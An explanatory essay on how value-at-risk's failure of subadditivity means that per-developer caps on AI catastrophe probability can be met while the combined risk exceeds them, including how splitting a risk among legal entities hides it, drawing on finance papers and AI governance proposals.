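# Value-at-risk, subadditivity and the splitting of AI catastrophe risk across developers and years

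## What a cap on catastrophe probability is, and how it relates to value-at-risk

Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would directly limit the probability of disaster. A regulator, or a company acting for itself, names a bad outcome, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills many people, and sets the highest probability it will accept. A developer whose system exceeds that probability must make the system safer or hold it back. Below, *cap* always means a limit of this sort, which can apply to one developer, one model or one period. Banks have used limits of the same mathematical form for decades under the name value-at-risk (VaR). Their experience shows that several risks can each stay within the limit but exceed it when combined.

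Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires first defining what counts as one. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper counts a terrorist incident involving AI as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. He and his co-authors took those thresholds from certain laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

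### Loss, level and value-at-risk

Let X be the loss that an activity causes over some period, in dollars, deaths or any other unit of harm. X is uncertain in advance, and it is never negative because it excludes the benefits of AI. Value-at-risk at level α, where α is a probability such as 95 or 99 per cent, is the smallest loss x such that X is at most x with probability at least α.

Suppose an activity causes no loss with probability 97 per cent, a loss of $5 million with probability 2 per cent, and a loss of $100 million with probability 1 per cent. Its VaR at the 95 per cent level is zero, because the probability of no loss is above 95 per cent. At the 98 per cent level VaR is $5 million, and at the 99.5 per cent level it is $100 million. A bank with a VaR limit fixes the level and keeps VaR below an agreed amount.

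A chance constraint, a term from mathematical optimisation, is a rule that a stated bad event may have probability at most ε (epsilon, usually a small number). Take "any loss at all" as the bad event, set ε = 1 − α, and write P for probability. The VaR limit and the chance constraint then turn out to be the same rule:

VaR of X at level α is zero ⇔ P(X ≤ 0) ≥ α

P(X ≤ 0) ≥ α ⇔ P(X > 0) ≤ 1 − α = ε

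The first line holds because X cannot be negative, so the lowest possible VaR is zero, and VaR equals zero exactly when the probability of no loss is at least α. The second line is equivalent to the first because X is either zero or positive. A 1 per cent cap on the probability of catastrophe is therefore the same as requiring VaR at the 99 per cent level to be zero.

Legal definitions of catastrophe usually count only harm above some floor, but a cap on the probability of catastrophe is still equivalent to a cap on VaR. If the floor is 50 deaths, the probability of more than 50 deaths is at most 1 − α exactly when VaR at level α is at most 50 deaths.

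The simplest model of a catastrophe is a loss of fixed size L that occurs with probability p and is otherwise zero. Its VaR at the 99 per cent level is zero if p is at most 1 per cent, and L if p is higher. The size of L does not affect whether the risk passes, so a flaw that would kill a hundred people is held to the same probability threshold as one that would kill a billion.

If every developer keeps within a cap of 1 per cent a year, is the total probability of catastrophe bounded, and at what figure? The public's concern is the tolerated total, the highest catastrophe probability that society accepts from all developers over the whole period considered. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observes that scholars tend to discuss the risk management of individual companies, although society is accepting risk from all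 of them collectively. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) adds that a collection of models might trigger a catastrophe, in which case the event might not appear in any one developer's accounts. In finance, the equivalent worry is that VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a combination can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts.

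### What a cap can cover

Later proposals for AI risk limits often cite *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of a harm. In one of its examples, the chance that cybercriminals use a given AI system to do X amount of economic damage may rise by no more than Y percentage points.

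Besides choosing X and Y, whoever sets the rule must decide which routes to harm count, over what period, in which places, and through what chain of causes. These choices change how much risk a given number permits. Koessler and colleagues say that a threshold should be stricter the fewer scenarios it covers, since each scenario makes up a smaller part of the whole. Their example is American rocket launches. The industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure), and then moved to one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The three old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the total hardly changed. If each danger had been given its own limit of 100 in a million, the total would have been about three times as high.

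The limit should also be lower for one year than for ten. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit AI because companies already plan by the year. But they note that a group using a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years, so the harm would fall outside a twelve-month period. They suggest the geographic scope may have to be the whole world, since the companies sell everywhere.

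At a minimum, they require that the harm would not have happened without the model. They also consider a narrower causation rule that counts attacks by malicious users but not harm to workers displaced by AI. A threshold can also refer to either absolute risk or marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline.

Their paper deals mostly with single decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. A limit on such decisions naturally applies to each model, and a developer that releases five models in a year makes the decision five times. A cap on the developer would cover all five releases together.

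Caps by scenario fit the way analysts estimate these risks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide a field such as cyber offence by attacker, target and method of attack, choose the most relevant combinations, and model each one separately. They estimate how often an attack begins, how likely it is to run to completion, and how much damage follows. They then combine these estimates by simulation into claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". Such a claim is in effect a statement about VaR, because if damages exceed $Y with probability 5 per cent, VaR at the 95 per cent level is at most $Y. The weakness of caps by scenario is that they place no limit on scenarios that nobody modelled.

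### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Most rules now in force for AI do not mention the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues sort the alternatives by what they measure.

A compute threshold is a limit set on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations, and a 2023 US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required companies to notify the government above 10^26. Regulators can check compute early and easily, but it is only loosely related to danger, so the paper recommends using it as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely.

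A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, for instance whether it can guide someone through making a biological weapon. A model that crosses the threshold needs extra safeguards before work on it continues. Capability indicates danger better than compute does, but it leaves out how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society can defend itself.

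A risk threshold concerns the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Only this one is a cap in the sense used here.

Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the best of these tools in principle, but they do not think anyone should rely on them yet. Past incidents supply little data, the reasons AI systems fail are poorly understood, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. A firm also has an incentive to produce a low risk estimate if it may proceed only when the estimate is low.

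Such estimates improve very slowly with experience. A developer that runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in a year has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one, and a developer that runs a 5 per cent risk still has a 95 per cent chance. A year without catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence that a developer kept to a 1 per cent cap, and any judgement about whether it did depends almost entirely on the quality of the estimate.

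They recommend a compromise. A company first decides what probability of harm is acceptable, then models how capability could lead to harm, and finally looks for the capability level at which the probability would become too high. That level becomes the capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions rest mainly on capability tests, and risk estimates inform those decisions without settling them. The question about totals remains. If ten companies each derive their capability thresholds from a 1 per cent probability, those probabilities still have to be combined, even though no public rule mentions them.

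### How far anyone has put numbers on it

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They could define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, according to the wording reproduced in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). The companies mostly chose capabilities. As Murray and colleagues put it, their safety frameworks (the policies in which developers explain how they manage severe risks) set thresholds for what models can do, not for the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also describes capability thresholds as the main way the field decides what risk to accept.

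The most detailed check is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13.

The missing element is the probability of harm a company would accept. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept. For misuse, xAI gives a figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, also without a probability, and it gives no tolerance for loss of control over an AI system. Meta lists in some detail the outcomes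 it wants to prevent and says it hopes its approach will encourage research on quantifying risk. None of the twelve frameworks describes a process for choosing the company's tolerance.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company could have a figure that it does not publish. The commitments also change. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report from September 2026, notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a pledge in 2026 to halt development if it could not control the risks.

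Legislators have put numbers on severity too. According to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes blocking AI models if more than 50 people risk dying*, Anthropic has circulated a draft American bill that would let a court block a model's release over a catastrophic risk. Its criteria include more than 50 potential deaths or $1 billion in damage, similar to those in California's Senate Bill 53. Where a cap would give a probability, the bill requires the risk to be "foreseeable and imminent", which two judges could easily read differently. Raman and colleagues give guidance on setting thresholds but decline to draw explicit red lines themselves. Caputo and colleagues offer the template "X% chance of Y harm", with a 1 per cent chance of serious harm as an example of an acceptable risk and a 5 per cent chance as an unacceptable one, but only to illustrate how a table of risks might look. They write that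 who should set the real figures is a political question that currently falls to the companies.

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from one in ten million per year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He reasons that the acceptable chance of human extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. A cap of one in 100 million would require VaR to be zero at the 99.999999 per cent level.

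It is less clear what the figure applies to. The meltdown limit is annual, but Russell does not say whether the extinction limit is, or whether it covers one company or all of them. His comparisons with present risk vary accordingly. In the 2025 article he calls current systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he cites engineers who put the probability of catastrophe at 60 or 70 per cent and concludes that the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The two multiples differ by at least a factor of ten, and either would be alarming if the estimates behind them were sound. But a regulator could not enforce a cap without first deciding what period and which companies it covers. Speaking to NDTV, Russell also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.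 That would mean a separate cap for each scenario, and regulators would likewise need to know how much risk the caps allow in combination.

The physicist Max Tegmark asks for an estimate instead of a limit. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports his proposal that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first atomic test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million. A cap would have required Compton to state beforehand the highest probability he would accept.

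People disagree about whether such probabilities can be estimated for AI. Prothom Alo quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, who puts the risk that AI kills all humans over the next decade at more than 10 per cent. It also quotes Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing in Canberra, who calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific". The worked examples here and below do not depend on who is right. Their percentages are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates of the danger or suggestions about how much of it to tolerate.

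## Why value-at-risk can rate a combination above or below its parts

In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath published *Coherent Measures of Risk*, which sets four conditions for a measure of financial risk. A loss that is at least as large in every outcome should never get a lower figure. If a position doubles in size, its risk should double. A sure gain should lower the figure by exactly the amount of the gain. VaR meets these three conditions but can break the fourth, subadditivity, which requires of a risk measure ρ (the Greek letter rho) that for any two losses X and Y

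ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

Artzner and his co-authors required subadditivity because "a merger does not create extra risk", as quoted in *Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005).

Subadditivity also lets a firm delegate risk control, as Haugh notes in *Risk Measures*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University. If every trading desk keeps its risk within a limit, the bank's total risk cannot exceed the sum of the limits, so nobody has to model all the desks at once. Separate caps on AI developers rely on the same property. A developer within its cap has a VaR of zero. If VaR were subadditive, the combined VaR of any group of such developers would be at most the sum of their VaRs, which is zero, so the group would be within the cap too.

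### Two loans

Suppose a bank holds two loans. Each loses 100 with probability 4 per cent and otherwise loses nothing, and the defaults are independent. At the 95 per cent level each loan has a VaR of 0, because the probability of no loss is 96 per cent. For the pair:

P(no default) = 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16 per cent

P(at least one default) = 7.84 per cent

P(two defaults) = 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16 per cent

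The probability of no loss is now below 95 per cent, while the probability of losing at most 100 is 99.84 per cent. The pair's VaR is therefore 100, although the VaRs of its parts sum to 0.

The figure of 100 is reasonable, since a bank with both loans is more likely to see a default than a bank with one. The two zeros are misleading, because the expected loss is 4 on each loan and 8 on the pair, but VaR at this level does not count a 4 per cent risk.

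With more loans, the effect can reverse a ranking. Haugh considers bonds that cost 100 each and after a year pay 105 with probability 98 per cent and nothing with probability 2 per cent. An investor who buys 100 units of a single bond has a 2 per cent chance of losing the whole 10,000. The holding's 95 per cent VaR is minus 500, a gain, because losses are net of interest. An investor who buys one unit each of 100 independent bonds will almost certainly lose no more than a small part of the money, but that portfolio has a VaR of 25, the net loss from five defaults. VaR ranks the diversified portfolio as riskier, which Haugh calls "absolute nonsense".

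Suppose instead that the bank's two loans each have a 6 per cent probability of default. The probability of no loss on one loan is then 94 per cent, just below the confidence level, so each loan has a VaR of 100 and the two sum to 200. The probability that both default is only 0.36 per cent, so the pair's VaR is 100. VaR therefore rates the pair at half the risk of its parts, although combining the loans leaves the total expected loss at 12.

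Combining the loans helps only if people can share the loss. Suppose two lenders each hold one of these loans, with a 6 per cent chance of losing 100. If they pool the loans and split the result, each loses 50 with probability 11.28 per cent and 100 with probability 0.36 per cent. For a lender that can absorb a loss of 50 but would go bankrupt at 100, pooling cuts the chance of bankruptcy from 6 per cent to 0.36 per cent. Insurance benefits policyholders in the same way.

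If a loss of 50 is enough to bankrupt a lender, pooling raises its chance of ruin from 6 per cent to 11.64 per cent. Catastrophes are similar, because two companies cannot halve an engineered pandemic by sharing it, and the chance that society suffers at least one catastrophe never falls when another developer adds its risk. If two developers each run an independent 6 per cent risk, the drop in value-at-risk from 200 to 100 means only that two catastrophes in the same period are unlikely. Even Haugh's ranking would make sense if a single default were a disaster, because the holder of one bond would face a 2 per cent chance of disaster and the holder of a hundred different bonds about 87 per cent.

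A change of level is enough to produce both effects with the same pair of loans. For the two loans that default with probability 4 per cent:

| Level of VaR | Sum of the separate VaRs | VaR of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| up to 92.16% | 0 | 0 |
| above 92.16%, up to 96% | 0 | 100 |
| above 96%, up to 99.84% | 200 | 100 |
| above 99.84% | 200 | 200 |

Mohammed (2025), in *VaR at Its Extremes*, proves that this pattern holds generally for uncertain losses whose lowest possible value is zero. If the VaR of a combination is below the sum of its parts' VaRs at one level, it must be above the sum at another. The only exceptions are losses where one never rises when the other falls, and for those VaR is exactly additive. Every other combination violates subadditivity over a range of levels. For two independent all-or-nothing risks of equal probability, the range covers every cap from the probability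 of a single risk up to, but not including, the probability that at least one occurs. Two developers exactly at their cap always fall inside this range, so a regulator cannot avoid the problem by choosing a different level.

### Indifference to severity

A cap on the probability of catastrophe ignores how large the catastrophe would be, so a developer can meet the cap by making a catastrophe less likely, even if the same change makes the system far more dangerous. Suppose an AI system has a 1.1 per cent chance of causing 1,000 deaths. Its VaR at the 99 per cent level is 1,000 deaths, so it breaks a 1 per cent cap. The developer then redesigns the system so that it has a 0.9 per cent chance of causing a billion deaths instead. VaR falls to 0 and the system meets the cap, but expected deaths rise from 11 deaths to 9 million.

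The *Actuarial Review* column *In Praise of Value at Risk* recommends calculating VaR at several levels. That would reveal the change of design, because VaR at the 99.9 per cent level rises from 1,000 deaths to a billion. The equivalent for AI would be a series of caps, with a lower permitted probability for each higher death toll. These caps would take account of severity, but two developers that each used the full permitted probability for a given death toll could still exceed it together. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, also takes account of severity.

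### Where the failures come from

VaR can fail to be subadditive when losses are very skewed, have very heavy tails, or depend on each other in an unusual way. Actuarial Review takes this list from a textbook by Alexander McNeil, Paul Embrechts and Rüdiger Frey.

The losses on the loans are extremely skewed, since each loan usually loses nothing and occasionally loses everything. Smoother losses can behave the same way. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two independent assets whose returns usually follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but which each have a 0.9 per cent chance of a sudden drop of 10. At the 99 per cent level each asset has a VaR of 3.1, not much more than the 2.3 it would have without the drops, because the chance of a drop is less than the 1 per cent that the level leaves out. The chance of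 at least one drop in the pair is about 1.8 per cent, which is more than 1 per cent, so the pair's VaR is 9.8, compared with 6.2 for the sum of the separate VaRs.

Heavy tails cause a different kind of failure. A loss has a power-law tail with index a if, for large x, the probability of a loss above x is roughly proportional to x^(−a). Doubling x reduces that probability to about a quarter of its previous value when a is 2, but only to about 71 per cent when a is 1/2. The Pareto distribution, the standard example, has an infinite mean when a is 1 or less, so the average of observed losses never settles at a finite value as more data come in.

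For two independent Pareto losses whose smallest value is 1, Daníelsson and colleagues show why the index matters. A very large total almost always comes from one very large loss, so the chance that the total exceeds x is about twice the chance that a single loss does. With ε = 1 − α, as before, and for small ε:

VaR of each loss = (1/ε)^(1/a)

VaR of the pair ≈ (2/ε)^(1/a)

VaR of the pair ÷ sum of the separate VaRs ≈ 2^(1/a) ÷ 2

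The ratio is about 0.71 when the index is 2, so combining the losses reduces VaR. When the index is 1/2, the ratio is 2 and combining them doubles VaR. Ibragimov (2005), in *Portfolio Diversification and Value at Risk Under Thick-Tailedness*, finds the same division in wider families of distributions. He concludes that VaR is coherent when tails are not extremely heavy and that extremely heavy tails always violate coherence. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, show that for independent Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less, the VaR of the sum exceeds the sum of the VaRs at every level, not only at extreme ones.

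Actuarial Review repeats Glyn Holton's analogy for risks like these. Someone must drink from one of several wells, one of which is poisoned. The best course is to choose one well and, if they survive, keep using it rather than mix water from all of them.

Such tails appear in data on real disasters. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates of the index: 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and from cyber incidents, 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics. One objection is that no event can kill more people than are alive, so real harm has a ceiling and the true mean must be finite. Chen and Wang reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that imposing a ceiling can produce variable or misleading results. For example, if the index is 1/2 and the smallest loss is 1, the mean is about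 2,000 when losses are capped at a million and about 20,000 when they are capped at 100 million. The problem with VaR can also persist under a ceiling. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) extends to bounded losses the finding that pooling raises risk, although Mohammed's theorems imply that VaR cannot then fail at every level.

If the two 4 per cent loans always default together, the chance of any loss stays at 4 per cent, and the pair's VaR at the 95 per cent level is 0, the same as the sum of the parts. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss rises to 7.84 per cent, and if they never coincide, it rises to 8 per cent. Both figures exceed 5 per cent, so the pair's VaR is above 0 and subadditivity fails, even though a joint default costs twice as much as a single one.

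Actuarial Review shows that practically any two losses can violate subadditivity if they depend on each other in the right way. It takes 10,000 simulated years of each loss and uses the hundredth-largest value as the 99 per cent VaR. It then pairs the hundred worst years of one loss with the hundred worst of the other in reverse order, the largest with the smallest. If the values all differ, every paired total exceeds the sum of the two VaRs, because neither loss is below its own VaR and at least one is above it. The hundredth-largest total, which is the VaR of the combined loss, therefore exceeds that sum too. The column calls this a "circus trick" because the pattern breaks subadditivity at only one confidence level and makes the tail thinner at higher ones.

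Shared shocks, such as a recession that hits every asset, are a more ordinary form of dependence. Ibragimov and Walden, in *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness*, find that diversification is still the best policy for moderately heavy-tailed losses with finite means, provided an investor can hold all the risks in the model. For extremely heavy-tailed losses, diversifying is still worse than not diversifying.

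### The defence of value-at-risk

Banks and their regulators kept using VaR after 1999 because it needs less data than the alternatives and is easier to check against later results. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that this preference is often justified, and they conclude in their 2005 draft that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure.

Haugh proves that VaR is subadditive at every level from 50 per cent upwards for losses with elliptical distributions, a class that includes the bell curve. Apart from the mean, the VaR of each such loss is a constant times the length of a vector, and the length of the sum of two vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths.

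Daníelsson and colleagues wanted a general result for fat-tailed returns. Their main theorem concerns two assets whose large losses jointly follow a power law with the same index. The index must be above 1, and the extreme losses must not always occur in one fixed proportion. VaR is then subadditive "sufficiently deep in the tail region", whatever the dependence between the assets. If the indices differ, a slightly weaker result holds. The theorem does not specify how deep is sufficient, so they ran simulations at the levels banks use.

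One study simulated pairs of returns from Student-t distributions with different tail indices. With an index of 3, no correlation and 1,000 observations per asset, the estimated 99 per cent VaR violated subadditivity in 1,599 of 10 million trials. With an index of 1, it did so in about 4 million. Some violations came from the estimation method. Historical simulation takes VaR directly from past returns, so a few extreme days can determine the estimate. With an index of 2, it produced 926 violations in 100,000 trials, and fitting a smooth curve to the hundred largest losses reduced the number to 4. The study also tested 49,141 pairs of S&P 500 shares, with 5,000 daily returns for each share. It found no violations at the 99 per cent level. At 99.9 per cent, historical simulation produced 410, and the fitted curve produced 59 or 89, depending on how much of the tail it covered.

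This is good evidence for ordinary shares. The 2005 draft makes exceptions for currencies with a fixed exchange rate that may suddenly be devalued, and for bonds that either pay or default. It attributes these exceptions to "super fat tails", meaning infinite means, but that is a loose description of a bond, which can lose no more than the investor put in. A rare jump in value, such as a devaluation or default, is enough to make subadditivity fail.

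The draft includes a simulation of assets that each have a 0.5 per cent chance of a downward jump of about 10. When the jumps were independent and each trial had a million observations, the 99 per cent VaR broke subadditivity in 43.8 per cent of trials, and the 95 per cent VaR in none. The mixed result at 99 per cent probably reflects the choice of jump probability. The chance that at least one of the two assets jumps is 0.9975 per cent, which is so close to 1 per cent that sampling noise could determine whether a trial breaks subadditivity. If the jump probability were 0.6 per cent, the chance of at least one jump would be about 1.2 per cent and nearly every trial would break subadditivity, while at 0.4 per cent almost none would.

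All-or-nothing catastrophes fall outside the theorem because a loss that is either zero or L has no tail beyond L for a power law to describe. Real catastrophes vary in size, but subadditivity can still fail when that variation is included. Suppose two developers each have an independent 0.9 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the death toll follows a power law with an index of 2. The theorem now applies, but only at sufficiently high levels. At the 99 per cent level each developer's VaR is 0, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.8 per cent, so the pair's VaR is positive and subadditivity fails, whatever the distribution of the death toll. The theorem's guarantee can begin only above the 99.1 per cent level, where each developer's own VaR is positive. A cap set at such a level would limit the chance of catastrophe to less than 0.9 per cent, which both developers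 already exceed.

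## How one risk can be divided so that every piece passes

When the VaR of a combined portfolio exceeds the sum of the VaRs of its parts, a firm can lower its total VaR by splitting the portfolio. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, a paper on alternatives to VaR, warned that a large firm might split into two smaller ones for this reason. Galichon (2010), in *The VaR at Risk*, showed that a company free to create any number of subsidiaries can reduce the capital it must hold under a VaR rule to zero without getting rid of any risk.

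### Cutting a loss into bands

Galichon considers a company whose regulator makes each subsidiary hold capital equal to its own VaR. The owners cannot use this capital elsewhere because it is held as a buffer against losses, so they want the total requirement to be low. The company's total loss X lies between zero and some maximum M and has a continuous distribution, so no single value has a positive probability. Galichon divides X among the subsidiaries in three steps.

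1. Choose cut points between 0 and M so that the loss falls in each band with probability below 1 − α.
2. Give each band to one subsidiary. If the loss falls in its band, that subsidiary bears the whole loss. Otherwise it bears nothing.
3. Add up the requirements. Each subsidiary loses nothing with probability above α, so each VaR is zero, and so is the sum.

In every outcome, one subsidiary bears all of X and the others bear nothing, so the group's total loss is the same as before.

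Suppose the loss is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100 million. Its VaR at the 95 per cent level is $95 million. If that range is split into twenty bands, each $5 million wide, the loss has a 5 per cent chance of falling in any given band, which is just low enough for every subsidiary to have a VaR of zero. (Galichon's definition of VaR is slightly stricter and would require a twenty-first band.) The subsidiary responsible for the top band has a 5 per cent chance of losing between $95 million and $100 million, yet it need not hold any capital.

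The saving depends on which subsidiary pays in which outcome. Suppose the twenty subsidiaries instead cover losses in layers, so that one pays the first $5 million of any loss, another pays the next $5 million, and so on. Nineteen of them have a VaR of $5 million and the one covering the top layer has a VaR of zero, so the sum is $95 million, the same as for the undivided company. Losses in different layers never move in opposite directions, and Galichon calls this the regulator's best case.

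A company could approximate the bands with ordinary financial contracts. Each subsidiary's position resembles a digital option, which pays out only if a quantity ends up in a stated range, and traders can build something close to one from standard options. But Galichon says the example is far too stylised to model what happened in the credit markets in 2007 and 2008.

### A loss that cannot be cut

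Dividing a loss into bands doesn't work when the loss is all-or-nothing, because the only possible nonzero loss is L. Galichon instead uses a lottery in which the parent company sets up N subsidiaries and, when a loss occurs, picks one at random to cover the full amount. Each subsidiary has at most a 1/N chance of paying, so if N is at least 1/(1 − α), each subsidiary's VaR is zero, even if the loss is certain.

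Fewer subsidiaries are enough when the loss is unlikely. Let q be the probability of catastrophe and ε the cap:

probability that a given piece bears the catastrophe = q/N

q/N ≤ ε ⇔ N ≥ q/ε

If a catastrophe probability q is divided into q/ε equal pieces (rounded up), each piece passes a cap of ε. For example, a 5 per cent risk passes a 1 per cent cap when it is split into five equal pieces.

| | Undivided risk | Each of five pieces | The five pieces combined |
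|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| VaR at the 99% level | L | 0 | L |
| Expected loss | 0.05 L | 0.01 L | 0.05 L |
| Within a 1% cap | no | yes | no |

The five probabilities add up to exactly 5 per cent because no two pieces ever bear the same catastrophe.

An AI developer could reproduce the effect of Galichon's lottery through the way it distributes customers, although it cannot transfer a catastrophe to a subsidiary as an insurer transfers a claim. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that one customer of a model will use it to build a weapon this year, and no chance that two will. The developer sets up five legal entities, each running its own copy of the model, and assigns customers to them at random. Each entity then has a 1 per cent chance of serving the dangerous customer, so each meets a 1 per cent cap, but the public still faces a 5 per cent risk.

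Dividing a risk hides it only to the extent that the pieces fail in different circumstances. If the danger is a flaw that would make every copy of the model fail together, the same reorganisation leaves each of the five entities with a 5 per cent chance of failure, and all of them exceed the cap.

Running many subsidiaries also costs money. Galichon suggests that a regulator could charge a firm for its complexity. *Risk sharing for capital requirements with multidimensional security markets* (2018) assumes that the cost of splitting eventually rises without limit, which stops a parent company from splitting indefinitely. These costs matter most when a scheme requires hundreds of subsidiaries. They would only weakly deter a developer that needed five, since a few extra companies cost little compared with training a frontier model.

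### How much splitting can save

The statistician Ruodu Wang has turned the benefit of splitting into a measure. Wang (2016), in the course slides *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, summarises the results of his paper *Regulatory Arbitrage of Risk Measures* (2015), which appeared in the journal *Quantitative Finance* in 2016. For a risk measure ρ and a loss X, he defines

Ψ(X) = the lowest total ρ(X₁) + … + ρ(Xₙ) over all ways of dividing X into any number of pieces

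Φ(X) = ρ(X) − Ψ(X)

The regulatory arbitrage, Φ(X), is the largest reduction a firm can obtain by splitting X. It is zero for every loss exactly when ρ is subadditive. If no lowest total exists, Ψ is the lowest value the totals can approach.

Wang sorts risk measures by how large Φ can become. A measure is free of regulatory arbitrage if Φ is zero for every loss, and its arbitrage is limited if Φ is finite for every loss. The arbitrage is called unlimited if Φ is infinite for at least one loss, and infinite if Φ is infinite for every loss. VaR has infinite regulatory arbitrage at every level strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. Expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, is free of regulatory arbitrage because it is coherent.

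Galichon's method brings the requirement down to zero and no further because it does not let any piece have a negative VaR. Wang also allows negative-VaR pieces, which usually make a profit, so the saving can be infinite. Righi and Moresco (2020) adapt Wang's theorem in *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures*, and their proof shows how a firm could exploit such pieces.

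A firm can lower its total VaR requirement at the 99 per cent level by placing its original risk in one subsidiary and creating 101 others that bet against one another. One of the 101, picked at random, loses $100 million and each of the others gains $1 million, so the gains and losses always cancel. Each has a 1/101 chance of losing, or about 0.99 per cent. This is below 1 per cent, so its VaR excludes the loss and equals minus $1 million. Together, the 101 bets subtract $101 million from the total requirement. If the firm multiplies the stakes by a thousand, they subtract $101 billion.

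No real subsidiary could bear unlimited losses, so an infinite saving is mainly a reason to distrust the formula. Such a saving also cannot arise for catastrophes as defined here, because their losses are never negative. The VaR of a piece therefore cannot fall below zero, and splitting can save at most L. But a piece needs only a VaR of zero to meet a cap on the probability of catastrophe.

Wang's favourable verdict on expected shortfall applies to splitting. Koch-Medina and Munari (2016) argue in *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall* that the measure may still allow regulatory arbitrage when regulators use it as a global test of solvency. They are probably referring to arbitrage through the choice of currency, because Wang's slides credit them with a theorem that whether a firm passes under expected shortfall can depend on the currency of its accounts, whereas under VaR it cannot.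 A limit on deaths would not have that problem.

### Corporate groups under Solvency II

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, uses a VaR rule that requires a company to hold enough capital to have a 99.5 per cent chance of avoiding ruin over the next twelve months. *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (Weber, 2017) examines what happens when an insurer forms a network of legally separate companies and uses binding agreements to move losses among them.

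If the regulator assesses each company separately, the network can reduce its total requirement to the amount it would need if the best possible outcome were certain. To do this, it needs enough companies for their permitted ruin probabilities to add up to at least 100 per cent, which means 200 companies if each is allowed a 0.5 per cent probability of ruin.

Smaller networks gain too. Applied to VaR, one of Weber's theorems gives the lowest total requirement for N companies that each have a permitted probability of ε:

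lowest sum of the N separate VaRs = VaR of the whole loss at level 1 − Nε (for Nε below 1)

Ten companies that each meet the 99.5 per cent standard can together hold as little capital as one company under a 95 per cent standard. With a hundred companies, the effective standard is 50 per cent.

The formula also answers a question Galichon left open, which is how much a firm can save when it may create only a limited number of subsidiaries. By splitting an all-or-nothing loss among N subsidiaries, a firm can hide the loss if its probability is at most Nε, but it saves nothing if the probability is higher. Four entities under a 1 per cent cap could hide a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe, but with a 5 per cent risk at least one of them would exceed the cap.

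Weber's obvious remedy is to assess the whole group from a single consolidated balance sheet, on which transfers between members cancel out. Solvency II essentially requires this of corporate groups, but Weber doubts that the requirement is enough, because a network could include companies outside the European Economic Area and avoid classification as a group. VaR even gives insurers a reason to avoid that classification. Under a coherent measure, a group could never lose by consolidating.

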